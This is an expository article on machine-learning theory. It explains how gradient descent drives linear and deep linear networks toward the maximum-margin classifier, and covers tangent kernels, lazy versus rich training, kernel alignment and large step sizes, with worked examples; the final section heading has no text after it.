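# Max-margin bias and kernel alignment in linear networks, and how far they carry over to deep nonlinear ones

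## What are linear networks, margins and tangent kernels?

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then usually applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry of the result. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. A linear network is a neural network without the activations. For an input vector x it computes

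f(x) = W_L ... W_1 x,

where the depth L is the number of weight matrices. If the output is a single number, the matrices multiply out to one vector β = (W_L ... W_1)^T, and f(x) = β·x. However deep it is, then, a linear network computes nothing that an ordinary linear model could not.

Theorists study linear networks because their training is nonlinear yet simple enough to analyse mathematically. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for certain cases and found long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error, much as in simulations of nonlinear networks. A survey by Wendin and Altafini (2025), *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, lists other traits the two kinds of network share, including a non-convex loss and far more weights than the task needs. When a linear function can separate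 the classes in the data, gradient descent moves a linear network towards the classifier with the largest margin. During training, the network's tangent kernel, which records how a weight update for one example changes the output at another, also becomes more aligned with the labels.

### A network with two weights

The smallest linear network with more than one layer is f(x) = abx, where the input x and the weights a and b are single numbers. Doubling x doubles the output, so the function is linear in x, but it is not linear in the weights, because doubling both of them quadruples the output.

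Take one training example, x = 1 with target 1, and the squared loss ½(ab − 1)². Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against the slope of the loss. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps, which turns training into a differential equation and is often easier to analyse, as Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. Here the equations are

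da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab).

Each weight's rate of change depends on the other weight, and the right-hand sides contain products of three weights. A one-layer model f(x) = βx would obey the linear equation dβ/dt = 1 − β. If a and b start equal, their product β = ab obeys the logistic growth equation dβ/dt = 2β(1 − β). Starting from a = b = 0.01, the product takes about 4.6 units of time to reach one half and another 1.1 to reach 0.9. The one-layer model, starting from the same output, takes 0.7 to reach one half and another 1.6 to reach 0.9. The second layer adds a plateau and a sudden rise to training, even though both models can represent the same functions.

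The weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give β = 1, so they are different points in parameter space (the space of all the weights) but the same point in predictor space (the space of β).

### Which solution training reaches

Fitting the training data rarely determines which function a model learns. Suppose a linear model has two inputs and a single training example, x = (1, 2) with target 2. Every β with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits perfectly. Both (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8) do, so they have the same loss, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 0 and 0.4. If gradient descent adjusts β directly and starts from zero, every update is a multiple of (1, 2), so it must end at (0.4, 0.8), the shortest vector that fits. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, even though the loss has no penalty term favoring them.

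The form of the bias depends on the loss. In the example just given, squared loss has finite minima, and training can stop at one of them. In classification, the labels y are +1 or −1, the sign of f(x) is the predicted label, and the usual loss for one example is the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) or the simpler exponential loss exp(−y f(x)). Both of these losses keep falling as y f(x) grows but never reach zero.

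Now suppose the data are separable, meaning that some vector β* gives every training example the right sign. Lengthening β* always lowers the loss. An example with y f(x) = 1 has a logistic loss of 0.31, and at ten times the length the loss is 0.000045. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short argument that the gradient is not zero at any finite β. At every β, the loss on each example has a negative slope in the direction β*, so the gradient of the total loss cannot be zero. The loss approaches its lower limit only as the weight vector grows infinitely long, and gradient descent with a small enough step lengthens the vector without limit.

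The predicted labels depend only on the direction β/|β|, because lengthening β does not change the sign of β·x. This direction can converge even as the length of β diverges, and for gradient descent on a linear classifier it converges to the direction of largest margin.

### Margins, support vectors and KKT points

The margin of a linear classifier is the smallest value of y_i β·x_i / |β| over the training set. For a classifier that makes no errors, it is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. The hard-margin support vector machine is the classifier that makes this distance as large as possible. Its textbook form fixes the smallest value of y_i w·x_i at 1 and looks for the shortest vector:

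minimise |w|² subject to y_i w·x_i ≥ 1 for every i.

The margin of the solution is then 1/|w|, so the shortest vector has the largest margin.

For example, suppose the points (2, 0) and (3, 3) have label +1 and (0, −1) has label −1. The constraints are 2w₁ ≥ 1, 3w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest vector that meets them is w = (0.5, 1), with a margin of 0.89. The direction (1, 1) also classifies all three points correctly, but its margin is only 0.71. The points that lie exactly at the smallest margin for the solution, here (2, 0) and (0, −1), are called support vectors. The point (3, 3) lies far from the boundary, and removing it would not change w.

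The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the first-order test for an optimum, setting the derivative to zero, to problems with constraints. For the support vector machine, they require that w satisfy the constraints and be a sum of the vectors y_i x_i with non-negative coefficients, where only support vectors have non-zero coefficients. In the example, w = 0.25·(2, 0) + 1·(0, 1), and (3, 3) has coefficient zero. The support vector machine problem is convex, so any w that meets these conditions is optimal.

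A network with several layers has a second margin, because one can measure the length of either β or θ, the list of all the weights. Multiplying both weights of abx by c multiplies the output by c². A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by any positive c multiplies its output by c^L. Linear networks are homogeneous, and so are networks with the common ReLU activation max(0, z), provided they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first hidden layer. The normalised margin in parameter space is therefore the smallest y_i f(x_i) divided by |θ|^L. With x = 1 and label +1, the weights (1, 1) have a normalised margin of 0.5 and the weights (10, 0.1) have one of about 0.01, although both give the same function.

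Finding the largest margin in parameter space means minimising |θ|² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1. For deep networks this problem is generally not convex, so a point that satisfies the KKT conditions need not be even a local optimum. Vardi compares such a point to one where the gradient of an ordinary function is zero.

### The tangent kernel

A kernel is a function K(x, x') that measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their feature vectors. Its values on all pairs of training examples form the kernel matrix. Kernel methods fit a linear model to features chosen before training.

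Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that a network in training has a kernel of its own. The features of an input x are the derivatives of the output f(x) with respect to every weight, and the tangent kernel, often abbreviated NTK, is

K(x, x') = ∇f(x)·∇f(x').

It appears as soon as one asks how predictions move under gradient flow. Write ℓ_j for the loss on example j and ℓ_j' for its derivative with respect to the output f(x_j). The chain rule, applied twice, gives

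dθ/dt = −Σ_j ℓ_j' ∇f(x_j),

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x)·dθ/dt = −Σ_j K(x, x_j) ℓ_j'.

For squared loss, ℓ_j' is the error f(x_j) − y_j, so K(x, x_j) determines how fast the output at x moves per unit of error at x_j. In the two-weight network, the derivatives of abx with respect to a and b are bx and ax, so K(x, x') = (a² + b²)xx'. For the training example used above, the second equation then becomes dβ/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − β).

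The equation is exact for any differentiable network, but it is hard to solve because K depends on the weights, which change during training. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) explicitly makes the usual simplifying assumption that K stays close to its initial value. Under squared loss, the equation is then linear. The training errors split into components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, and a component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt).

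### Lazy and rich training

Training is lazy when the tangent kernel barely changes and rich when it changes substantially. A lazy network is effectively a kernel method with a kernel fixed by its architecture and initial weights. The rich regime is also called "feature learning" because the network learns new features during training.

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, given a particular scaling of the weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced the effect to scale rather than width. They showed that nearly any model can train lazily if its outputs start close to zero and are multiplied by a large factor. Their test for squared loss multiplies the initial error by the size of the model's second derivative, then divides by the square of the size of its first derivative.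 Training is lazy if the result is far below 1.

The two-weight network, again with x = 1 and target 1, shows both regimes. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, which makes the final kernel easy to compute.

| Starting weights | Test value | a² + b² at the start | a² + b² at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 100.02 |
| a = b = 0.01 | about 5,000 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| a = b = 10 | about 0.5 | 200 | 2 |

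When the weights start at (10, 0), the kernel changes by only 0.02% as the network fits the example, but when they start at (0.01, 0.01), it grows by a factor of 10,000. Large weights alone don't keep the kernel nearly constant. In the last row, the output starts at 100, far from the target, and the kernel shrinks by a factor of 100 during training.

The regime can affect what a network learns as well as how fast it learns. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) found that a simple linear network started from very large weights ends at the β that fits the data with the smallest Euclidean length, while one started from very small weights ends at the β that fits with the smallest sum of absolute values. No fixed kernel reproduces the second behavior. Chizat and colleagues observed that convolutional image classifiers perform worse when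 forced into the lazy regime, and thought it unlikely that this regime explains the success of deep learning.

In linear networks the rich regime is also called "saddle-to-saddle", because the weights stay near one saddle point of the loss for a while before moving to the next. Most of the exact theory for this regime concerns gradient flow. Stochastic gradient descent is noisy because it estimates each step from a random part of the data, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) still listed it as an open problem for fully connected linear networks in this regime.

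### Kernel alignment

If the kernel changes, one wants to know whether it changes in a useful direction. The standard yardstick is older than the tangent kernel. Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, proposed it in 2001 as a way to choose kernels. They argued that the ideal kernel for a vector of labels y is the matrix yy^T, which has +1 for every pair of examples with equal labels and −1 for every pair with opposite labels. Kernel alignment is the cosine of the angle between the actual kernel matrix and this ideal one:

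A = y^T K y / (||K||_F |y|²),

where ||K||_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. It runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 only if K is a positive multiple of yy^T. Multiplying K by a constant leaves A as it was, so a kernel that merely grows does not become better aligned. (The network abx is therefore too small to show any alignment. Its kernel can only change in size.)

Suppose two examples have labels y = (1, −1) and the kernel matrix has ones on the diagonal. If the off-diagonal entries are 0.5, then y^T K y = 1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, ||K||_F = √2.5 ≈ 1.58 and |y|² = 2, so A ≈ 0.32. An update that raises the output at the first example then also raises it at the second, where it should fall. If the off-diagonal entries are −0.5, y^T K y is 3 and A ≈ 0.95, and the same update lowers the output at the second example, as its label requires. The labels are an eigenvector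 of both matrices, with eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5, so with a fixed kernel and outputs that start at zero, the error decays at three times the rate when the entries are negative.

Low values of A need careful interpretation, because even a kernel matrix that relates no example to any other, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has A = 1/√n for n examples, which is 0.71 for two and 0.1 for a hundred. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, first centre the features by subtracting their average vector, and showed that without this step alignment can be a poor guide to accuracy. On one of their five datasets, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without. Centring also removes the contrast in the two-point example, where both matrices would have A = 1 exactly. Shan and Bordelon (2021),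 in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, apply the uncentred formula to the tangent kernel, and use "kernel alignment" for both the measure and its rise during training.

Two other quantities have similar names. Layer alignment compares a network's weight matrices with each other, without using labels. In linear networks that start from small weights, neighbouring matrices come to share their main directions, or singular vectors. Researchers also use centred kernel alignment to compare the internal activations of two networks and judge whether they represent the same inputs similarly. In that case the second kernel comes from another network, whereas in A it comes from the labels.

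## Why does a linear classifier trained by gradient descent approach the largest margin?

The simplest model that shows margin maximisation has a single layer, f(x) = w·x. Its tangent kernel is x·x' throughout training, so its kernel alignment cannot change. Training changes only w, and on separable data the direction of w approaches the direction of largest margin very slowly.

To shorten the formulas, we multiply each input by its label and write x_i for y_i x_i from here on. The classifier is then correct on an example of either class when w·x_i is positive.

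### The theorem

Soudry and colleagues study the total loss L(w) = Σ_i ℓ(w·x_i) and gradient descent with a fixed step size η. They make three assumptions.

- The data are separable.
- The loss ℓ is smooth and decreases to zero, and it has an exponential tail: for large u, its slope −ℓ'(u) is e^(−u) up to a relative error that itself shrinks exponentially.
- The step is small enough for the loss to fall every time. Precisely, η < 2/(Bσ²), where B is an upper bound on the rate at which the slope of ℓ changes (¼ for the logistic loss) and σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix.

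The logistic loss meets the second condition. The exponential loss has no finite B, but the theorem still holds for it if η is below 1/L(w(0)).

From any starting point, the weights after t steps are then

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the support vector machine solution, the shortest vector with ŵ·x_i ≥ 1 for every i. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and never grows faster than log log t. Since log t outgrows it, w(t)/|w(t)| converges to ŵ/|ŵ|. The exceptional datasets are those in which some support vector has coefficient zero in the KKT conditions, which happens with probability zero when the inputs come from a continuous distribution. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky proved convergence for these datasets too, in parallel work from 2018.

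Neither the starting point nor the step size affects the limit, whereas with squared loss the starting point can matter.

### Why the support vectors take over

With the exponential loss, the direction of each update is

−∇L(w) = Σ_i exp(−w·x_i) x_i.

The update is a sum of training examples with positive weights, and the examples with the smallest w·x_i have the largest weights. Suppose the direction of w converges while its length keeps growing. The differences between the values of w·x_i then grow too, and the exponential turns these differences into ratios between the weights. Eventually the examples with the smallest margin account for nearly the whole update.

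The three-point example from the previous section shows how quickly this happens. There ŵ = (0.5, 1), the two support vectors have ŵ·x = 1, and the third point, (3, 3), has ŵ·x = 4.5. If w is close to ŵ log t, the weights of the support vectors shrink like 1/t and the weight of the third point like 1/t^4.5. After a hundred steps, the third point's weight is about ten million times smaller than those of the support vectors.

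Because w grows without limit, its starting value and the early updates make up a share of it that shrinks to zero. Its limiting direction is therefore a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. If we rescale this vector so that its smallest margin is 1, it satisfies the KKT conditions of the support vector machine, so it is the machine's solution.

If w = g(t)ŵ, the support vectors have weights of e^(−g), so g grows at a rate proportional to e^(−g). This gives the logarithm, because the solution of dg/dt = e^(−g) is log t plus a term that soon becomes constant.

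This sketch assumes that the direction converges. The full proof instead substitutes ŵ log t + ρ(t) into the update rule. At each step, ŵ log t grows by about ŵ/t, which cancels the largest part of the gradient. For almost all datasets, what remains changes the length of ρ by at most a constant times 1/t^ν with ν > 1. These changes have a finite sum, so ρ stays bounded.

### An example with an exact solution

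Take two points, (1, 0) and (0, 2), with the exponential loss and w = (0, 0) at the start. The loss is exp(−w₁) + exp(−2w₂), and gradient flow gives two separate equations:

dw₁/dt = exp(−w₁) and dw₂/dt = 2 exp(−2w₂).

Their solutions are w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t). The support vector machine requires w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1, so ŵ = (1, 0.5). At the start, w moves in the direction (1, 2) because the longer input produces the larger gradient. The ratio w₂/w₁ then falls from 2 towards 0.5.

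| Time | Loss | w₂/w₁ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Both points are correctly classified from the start, so all of this turning happens at zero training error. It is also extremely slow, with the ratio reaching 0.51 only at a time of about 10^30.

In this example, the remainder w − ŵ ln t converges to (0, ln 2). This limit makes up for the different coefficients of the two support vectors, since ŵ = 1·(1, 0) + 0.25·(0, 2) and exp(−2 ln 2) = 0.25.

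### Training after the error reaches zero

The same rates hold for almost every dataset. The distance between w/|w| and its limit shrinks like 1/log t, as does the gap between the current margin and the largest one, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues constructed a dataset on which these rates are exact, so a better proof could not improve them. Halving the remaining margin gap requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

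The classifier can therefore still be changing when the training loss is tiny, and further training can reduce the number of errors on new data even while the loss on that data rises. If ŵ misclassifies a validation example, with ŵ·x = −c, then w·x is close to −c log t and the logistic loss on that example grows like c log t, so the total validation loss rises without limit. For this reason, Soudry and colleagues recommend monitoring the validation error rather than the validation loss.

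They saw this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The validation error fell only slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%. The theorem does not cover this network, which is nonlinear and has all its layers trained.

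### Intercepts, several classes and overlapping data

Classifiers usually include an intercept b, so that the output is w·x + b and the boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin. A common way to add the intercept is to append a constant 1 to every input. The theorem then applies to the longer vectors, and gradient descent minimises |w|² + b² subject to the margin constraints. The usual support vector machine minimises only |w|², so the two solutions can differ.

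For instance, let (2, 0) have label +1 and (0, 1) have label −1. The standard support vector machine finds w = (0.8, −0.4) and b = −0.6, and its boundary lies 1.12 from each point. Gradient descent with a 1 appended to each input maximises the margin in the space of these extended inputs instead. It tends to the direction of w = (0.67, −0.67) and b = −0.33, whose boundary lies only 1.06 from each original point.

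With more than two classes, the model has one weight vector w_k per class and predicts the class with the highest score w_k·x. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to several classes. Soudry and colleagues proved that for almost all separable datasets each w_k again grows like ŵ_k log t. The vectors ŵ_k minimise Σ_k |w_k|² subject to the correct class scoring at least 1 higher than every other class on every example. Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, also credit Ravi and colleagues (2024) with a proof of convergence to the multiclass maximum margin.

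Noise in the gradient does not seem to affect the limit much. In experiments, Soudry and colleagues found the same bias with stochastic gradient descent and with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to the current one. Nacson, Srebro and Soudry later proved this for stochastic gradient descent with small fixed steps. Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately, ended in a different direction in the same experiments by Soudry and colleagues.

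If no vector separates the data, the outcome depends on how the classes overlap. When they overlap in every direction, the logistic loss has a unique, finite minimum, as *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) notes, and there is no margin to maximise. Some datasets are only partly separable, and Ji and Telgarsky analysed these by splitting off the largest part that a linear classifier can separate.

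To illustrate, we can extend the exact example by giving its two points a third coordinate of zero and adding (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −2). No w₃ classifies both new points correctly, and the third weight settles at −0.23, where exp(−w₃) + exp(2w₃) is smallest. The first two weights grow exactly as before, so the direction of w still converges to that of (1, 0.5, 0), even though the classifier always gets at least one example wrong.

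### Which loss functions favour the largest margin

The argument relies on the support vectors' share of the gradient approaching 100%. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that this happens only if the slope of the loss falls faster than every power of u. For such losses, they proved that gradient descent on linear networks of any depth converges to the maximum-margin direction, provided that the loss goes to zero and the directions of the weights and gradients converge. For losses with polynomial tails, the limit is generally a different direction.

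In the two-point example, suppose that the loss behaves like 1/u for large u, so its slope is 1/u². A point with twice the margin of the other then has a quarter of its weight, however long w becomes. With this slope, the two equations give a limiting ratio w₂/w₁ of 0.79 instead of 0.5. The hinge loss also fails, because it is exactly zero beyond a certain margin, so gradient descent typically stops at a finite vector that depends on the starting point.

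Nacson and colleagues showed that, with a fixed step size and under mild technical conditions, no tail in the family they studied makes the margin converge faster than 1/log t, the rate that the exponential tail achieves. A lighter tail, such as exp(−u²), can slow convergence to 1/√(log t) because the gradient vanishes sooner. They said they had no intuitive explanation for why the exponential tail should be the best.

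Similar results predate the study of gradient descent's implicit bias in this setting. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) added an explicit penalty λ|w|² to the loss and let λ shrink to zero. According to Nacson and colleagues, they proved that the minimiser's direction approaches the maximum-margin direction if ℓ((1 − ε)u)/ℓ(u) goes to infinity as u grows, for every ε > 0. For the exponential loss this ratio is e^(εu), which goes to infinity. For a loss of 1/u it is the constant 1/(1 − ε), so the condition fails. Gradient descent without a penalty approaches the same direction as the penalised minimiser does when the penalty vanishes.

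The other forerunner is boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. AdaBoost, the best-known version, in effect reduces the exponential loss by changing one weight at a time. With small enough steps, it also maximises a margin, but one normalised by the sum of the absolute weights instead of their Euclidean length. The method of descent therefore determines which margin grows, even when the loss and model are the same.

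### Steps that grow as the loss falls

Convergence is slow because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. One remedy is to divide each step by the current loss. In gradient flow, this leaves the path of w unchanged and only makes w move along it faster. In the exact example, time t in the original flow corresponds to time ln(1 + t) + ¼ ln(1 + 4t) in the rescaled flow, so w travels as far in 17.6 units of rescaled time as it did in a million units of the original.

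Nacson and colleagues combined this division with a factor of 1/√(t+1) in ordinary gradient descent on the exponential loss, and proved that the margin gap then shrinks at least as fast as log t/√t, which is much faster than 1/log t. Normalised steps also helped when they trained a nonlinear network, a 28-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with the full training set at each step. The test error was 6.93% with normalised steps and 9.90% without. Standard training, with random batches, momentum and a weight penalty, did better than both, at 4.45%.

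Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, used even larger steps, of roughly η/L(w) with no upper limit on η. If the inputs have length at most 1 and margin γ, then after 1/γ² steps the average of the weight vectors so far has a loss of at most exp(−γ²η/4), so a large enough η makes the loss arbitrarily small. They also proved that on some very large datasets, every method that relies only on gradients of the full dataset needs on the order of 1/γ² steps just to classify all examples correctly.

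The loss may rise along the way, and Zhang and colleagues showed that allowing this affects how fast it converges. On a dataset of two points, if η is small enough that the loss never rises, reaching a loss of ε takes a number of steps proportional to ln(1/ε). That is still fast, and it does not require adapting the step size to the loss. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves exponential convergence without oscillation for a simple schedule of increasing step sizes set in advance.

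### Very large constant steps

Neural networks often train with a constant step size so large that the loss oscillates from step to step but falls over longer periods, a regime called the edge of stability. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues excludes this regime, so for some years nobody knew whether the margin result held there.

Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin direction with any constant step size η, if the support vectors span the data and all have positive coefficients. Their argument can be illustrated with the points (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), where the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). Both points push w₁ upwards, but they pull w₂ in opposite directions, and the net pull is always towards zero. A large step can carry w₂ past zero, which makes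 the loss oscillate. But the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, so w₂ can never overshoot by more than η. Since w₁ grows like (log t)/γ over t steps, the direction converges to (1, 0).

With small steps, the exponential and logistic losses have the same bias, but with large steps only the exponential loss can diverge, because its slope has no upper limit. On the same two points, Wu and colleagues found step sizes and starting values for which w₂ changes sign at every step, |w₂| stays above 2γw₁ and the exponential loss goes to infinity.

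Large steps can even reduce the loss faster. In *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) divided training with step size η into two phases. The loss oscillates for at most about η steps, then falls steadily like 1/(ηt). If η is proportional to the total number of steps T, the final loss is about 1/T². They also proved that, on a simple dataset, any constant step size that never raises the loss gives a final loss of at least a constant times 1/T.

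In 2026, several papers answered the question of whether the oscillating phase really lengthens in proportion to η. In *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) proved that for inputs with two coordinates, the phase's length has an upper bound that does not depend on η. To keep oscillating, w must repeatedly jump across the region of low loss. This region widens in the maximum-margin direction, so the jumps must get longer, and each one carries w further in that direction. When Crawshaw and Liu increased the step size exponentially in a test on 256 handwritten digits, the phase did not lengthen, and they conjectured that the result holds in every dimension.

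*Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, 2026) disproved the conjecture. For n examples with d coordinates and a small enough margin, the longest possible oscillating phase grows like (log η)^k, where k is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2. With three or more coordinates, an example whose weight has become negligible can regain its influence, because updates from the other examples reduce its margin. Each additional example that interacts this way can multiply the phase's length by log η. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) independently found an upper bound of the same kind, with a larger exponent.

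Musat and Boumal proved that, for a fixed dataset, gradient descent reaches any desired loss within 4n/γ² + 1 steps if η is large enough. This is compatible with the result of Wen and colleagues, who choose a new worst-case dataset for each step size, whereas Musat and Boumal keep the dataset fixed and increase the step size. As η grows, w/η behaves more and more like the perceptron, a classifier that corrects its weights only when it makes a mistake. The perceptron classifies every example correctly after finitely many corrections, and by then w is so long that the logistic loss is tiny.

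The table gives the number of steps each rule needs to reach a loss of ε. It leaves out constants, minor logarithmic factors and the dependence on n. The exponent p depends on the margin and the number of independent directions in the data.

| Step rule | Steps to reach loss ε |
|---|---|
| Small constant step | 1/(γ²ε) |
| Constant step proportional to 1/√ε | 1/(γ²√ε) |
| Constant step of 1/ε | (ln 1/ε)^p |
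| Small step divided by the loss | ln(1/ε)/γ² |
| Small step divided by the loss, with momentum | √(ln 1/ε)/γ |
| Large step divided by the loss | 1/γ² |

Much of this success with large steps depends on the data being separable. Gong and Li point out that on other data, large steps can trap gradient descent in a cycle that never reaches the minimum. A penalty on |w|² also makes the minimum finite, but Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025), in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, found that with separable data, large steps still reduced the number of steps needed from about κ to about √κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss.

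The counts in the table concern the loss, and a low loss does not imply a large margin. With the points (1, 0) and (0, 2) again, but the logistic loss and a step size of 100, the first step takes w from zero to (50, 100), where the loss is about 2 × 10^(−22). The margin there is 0.45, half of the largest possible value, and w₁ grows by only 2 × 10^(−20) per step. The direction still converges to (1, 0.5), but too slowly for any computer to show it. If the step size η grows in proportion to the number of steps T, even this guarantee is lost. Wu and colleagues could not prove a good margin for that case in their 2024 paper and left the question open.

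## What happens when a linear model has several layers?

In a network with several layers, gradient descent adjusts the matrices W_1, ..., W_L instead of β itself, so β takes a different path than in a one-layer model. If the network has a single output, β still ends up in the same maximum-margin direction. The proof relies on a quantity that gradient flow keeps constant.

### A conservation law for neighbouring layers

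Write R for the average loss on the training set and g for its gradient with respect to β. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to layer k is

∂R/∂W_k = (W_L ... W_(k+1))^T g^T (W_(k−1) ... W_1)^T.

Multiply this on the right by W_k^T, and multiply the corresponding gradient for layer k + 1 on the left by W_(k+1)^T. Both products equal

(W_L ... W_(k+1))^T g^T (W_k ... W_1)^T.

Under gradient flow each layer moves along its negative gradient, so W_(k+1)^T (dW_(k+1)/dt) = (dW_k/dt) W_k^T. Adding each side to its own transpose gives

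d/dt (W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1)) = d/dt (W_k W_k^T).

The difference W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1) − W_k W_k^T therefore never changes, for any differentiable loss and any dataset. In the two-weight network abx, for example, a² − b² stays constant. Neighbouring layers are balanced if the matrix difference is zero. Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, credit this conservation law to Sanjeev Arora, Nadav Cohen and Elad Hazan.

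The diagonal entries of each product add up to the squared Frobenius norm of the corresponding layer, which is the sum of its squared entries, so the squared norms of the two layers also differ by a constant. If two neighbouring layers start with squared norms of 1 and 4, these always differ by 3, which is a large gap relative to their size at the start but a small one once they have reached 100 and 103.

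### Why the layers approach rank one

Any matrix is a sum of terms σuv^T, where the numbers σ are its singular values and the unit vectors u and v are its left and right singular vectors. A matrix with only one non-zero singular value has rank one. The last layer of a network with a single output is one row, so it has rank one.

If the layers are exactly balanced, W_(L−1) W_(L−1)^T equals W_L^T W_L, which has rank one. So W_(L−1) also has rank one, and its left singular vector is the right singular vector of W_L, up to sign. The same argument applies to each layer below, down to the first. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that exact balance therefore requires every layer to have rank one from the start, and randomly chosen matrices do not have rank one.

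From an unbalanced start, the layers only approach this structure. Suppose W_2 starts as (1, 0), and W_1 has √2 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so that the squared norms are 1 and 4. By the conservation law,

W_1 W_1^T = W_2^T W_2 + C,

where C is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2. However large W_2 becomes, the first term on the right has rank one, and adding C can raise the second eigenvalue of the sum to 2 at most. When the squared norm of W_2 reaches 100, the squared singular values of W_1 add up to 103, and the larger one accounts for at least 98% of the total, compared with half at the start. The corresponding left singular vector of W_1 is then within 0.3 degrees of the line along W_2.

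In a deeper network, W_k^T W_k and W_k W_k^T have the same non-zero eigenvalues for every layer k, so the same argument applies to each layer in turn. Each weight matrix has one singular value that can grow, while the others stay bounded. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved that the squares of these other singular values sum to at most a constant D, which depends only on the starting weights and is zero for a balanced start.

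Starting with small weights has the same effect, without requiring large final weights. If all the weights in the example start 100 times smaller, C is 10,000 times smaller, and the second squared singular value of W_1 can never exceed 0.0002. This matters for squared loss, where the weights usually stay finite. According to Wendin and Altafini, when a linear network with several outputs is trained on squared loss from weights near zero, its layers also have nearly identical singular values and nearly matching singular vectors throughout training.

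### Convergence to the maximum margin

Ji and Telgarsky showed that on separable data the norms do grow. Their first theorem covers gradient flow on any loss with a continuous, negative slope that tends to zero for large margins and to infinity for large negative ones. It proves four things:

- The loss tends to zero.
- The norm of every layer tends to infinity.
- Each layer, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix u_k v_k^T.
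- Neighbouring layers align, so that |v_(k+1)·u_k| tends to 1.

In the product W_L ... W_1, each pair of matching singular vectors then multiplies to ±1, leaving only v_1. So β points along v_1, up to sign, and its length approaches the product of the layer norms.

For the exponential and logistic losses, a second theorem shows that β/|β| converges to the maximum-margin direction, as in a one-layer model. This holds for almost all datasets whose support vectors span the input space, though they only need to span the same space as the whole dataset.

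The proof of the first theorem uses alignment to show that the loss vanishes. Without alignment, large layers can still produce a small β. For example, multiplying W_2 = (10, 0) by a matrix whose first row is zero gives zero, however large the second row is.

1. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the full gradient. Since the loss cannot become negative, this rate has a finite total over all time.
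2. While the weights stay bounded, the gradient can approach zero only if β does too. But β cannot return to zero, because the loss is already below its value there. The weights must therefore leave every bounded region.
3. By the conservation law, all the layer norms grow together, and the layers align. This makes the product W_L ... W_2 large.
4. The gradient for the first layer has size |W_L ... W_2| |g|. If the loss stayed above some positive value, g could not approach zero, and the total in step 1 would be infinite. The loss therefore tends to zero.

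To prove the second theorem, Ji and Telgarsky split W_1 into a part along the maximum-margin direction and a part perpendicular to it. Once the perpendicular part of β exceeds a fixed length, the support vectors whose margins it reduces dominate the gradient, and the perpendicular part of W_1 stops growing. Since W_1 keeps growing, its perpendicular share shrinks to zero.

### What the theorems assume

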